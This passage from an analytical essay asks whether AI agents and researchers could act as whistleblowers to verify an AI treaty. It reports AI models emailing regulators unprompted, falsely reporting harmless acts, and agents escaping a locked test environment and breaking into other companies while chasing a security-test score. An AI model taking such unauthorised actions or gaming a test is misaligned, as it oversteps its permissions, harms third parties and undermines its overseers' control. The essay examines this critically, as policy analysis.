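A project run by AI agents would have many other witnesses, if agents count as witnesses. In May 2025 Anthropic described tests in which its model Claude Opus 4 had access to email and instructions to act boldly. When the model found apparent fraud, it sometimes wrote to regulators or journalists without being asked. In one case, it emailed the US Food and Drug Administration about what looked like falsified clinical trials.

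Later tests found that this behaviour depends heavily on the setting. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues put models in staged cases of misconduct and found that reporting rates varied widely between model families. Models reported more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when their task was more complex or they had a detailed procedure to follow. A secret project would presumably give its agents complex tasks and detailed procedures, and would not encourage them to report misconduct.

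Some models also tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets, when Anthropic tried out an automated testing tool called Petri in October 2025. Anthropic suspected that the models were following a familiar story pattern more than weighing the harm. If agents in an honest country carried out 10 million tasks a day and wrongly reported even one in a million, the inspectorate would receive 3,650 false reports a year, nearly twice as many as in the earlier example of 200 million adults.

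Developers have reasons to suppress reporting by their AI models, since customers don't want software that might report them by mistake. Anthropic asks its Claude models, in the constitution it published for them in January 2026, to basically rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. It accepts that such reporting could be right in principle, but says the models' judgement isn't good enough yet and society has no arrangements for handling their reports.

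Agents in a secret project would also need a way to reach the inspectors, and the government would probably cut their computers off from the internet. Such isolation can fail. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the agents were trying to raise their score on a security test, not to expose anyone. A treaty could hardly rely on agents breaking out, and a model that would escape to report a violation might also escape to do harm.

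The formula exaggerates the value of many agents. Ten thousand copies of one model have the same training and tend to respond similarly to the same situation, so they are more like one witness than 10,000. If a government trains the model to keep quiet, it silences nearly all the copies at once. In the terms used for Melman's workers, *q* is close to 1. The people who carried out that training would know about it, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but there may be only a handful of them.

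A treaty would probably do better to let inspectors question AI agents than to wait for the agents to come forward. Inspectors could ask a developer's agents what they had been working on and compare the answers with the declaration and the logs. The developer would have to prove that it had given inspectors the same agents it used in its work, not clean copies. That proof would depend on the technical checks, so questioning the agents would not be much of an independent safeguard if those checks failed.

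### When concentration would help

An optimist can fairly say that a *p* of 2 per cent isn't absurd for this profession. Nearly one in ten Anthropic employees signed the July letter, so *p* would reach about 2 per cent there if one in five of those signatories reported a secret project, even if nobody else did. Melman's only basis for hoping for such rates was an opinion poll. The inspectorate would also know who most of the experts were, could meet them regularly and would notice if several disappeared from public work. A government that wanted the best model could not easily exclude everyone who had expressed a worry, because some of those people are among the best researchers. The July signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines.

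A sceptic would answer that the government needs only enough good researchers, not all the best ones. Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten people did not sign. A secret project could recruit 20 of them, pay them well, give them security clearances, monitor them, and leave much of the remaining work to AI. If each had a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting the project before the model was finished, the chance of at least one report would be about 10 per cent. The Chinese government could run such a project with less fear of the press or the courts.

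Which of them is right depends mainly on where the violation happens. If a company breaks the rules using its ordinary staff, and inspectors already meet those staff in private, reporting could well be more reliable than Melman's scheme would have been for missiles, because the staff would understand more and each would have a regular and fairly safe chance to speak. This probably holds for American companies now, and might hold for Chinese ones if their government actually allowed the meetings.

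Reporting is likely to be less reliable for a secret state project with a small, hand-picked staff than it was for a large missile programme. It would be about as weak as it was for a hidden store of warheads, and reports would also have to arrive within weeks. Reports might still expose the chips before training began, so a treaty should give construction workers, suppliers and technicians the same protection as researchers.

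The case for relying on researchers will also weaken as AI does more of their work. Researchers' reports would be more useful for verifying an agreement reached while developers still need hundreds of people who understand a training run than one reached a few years later, when five might be enough.
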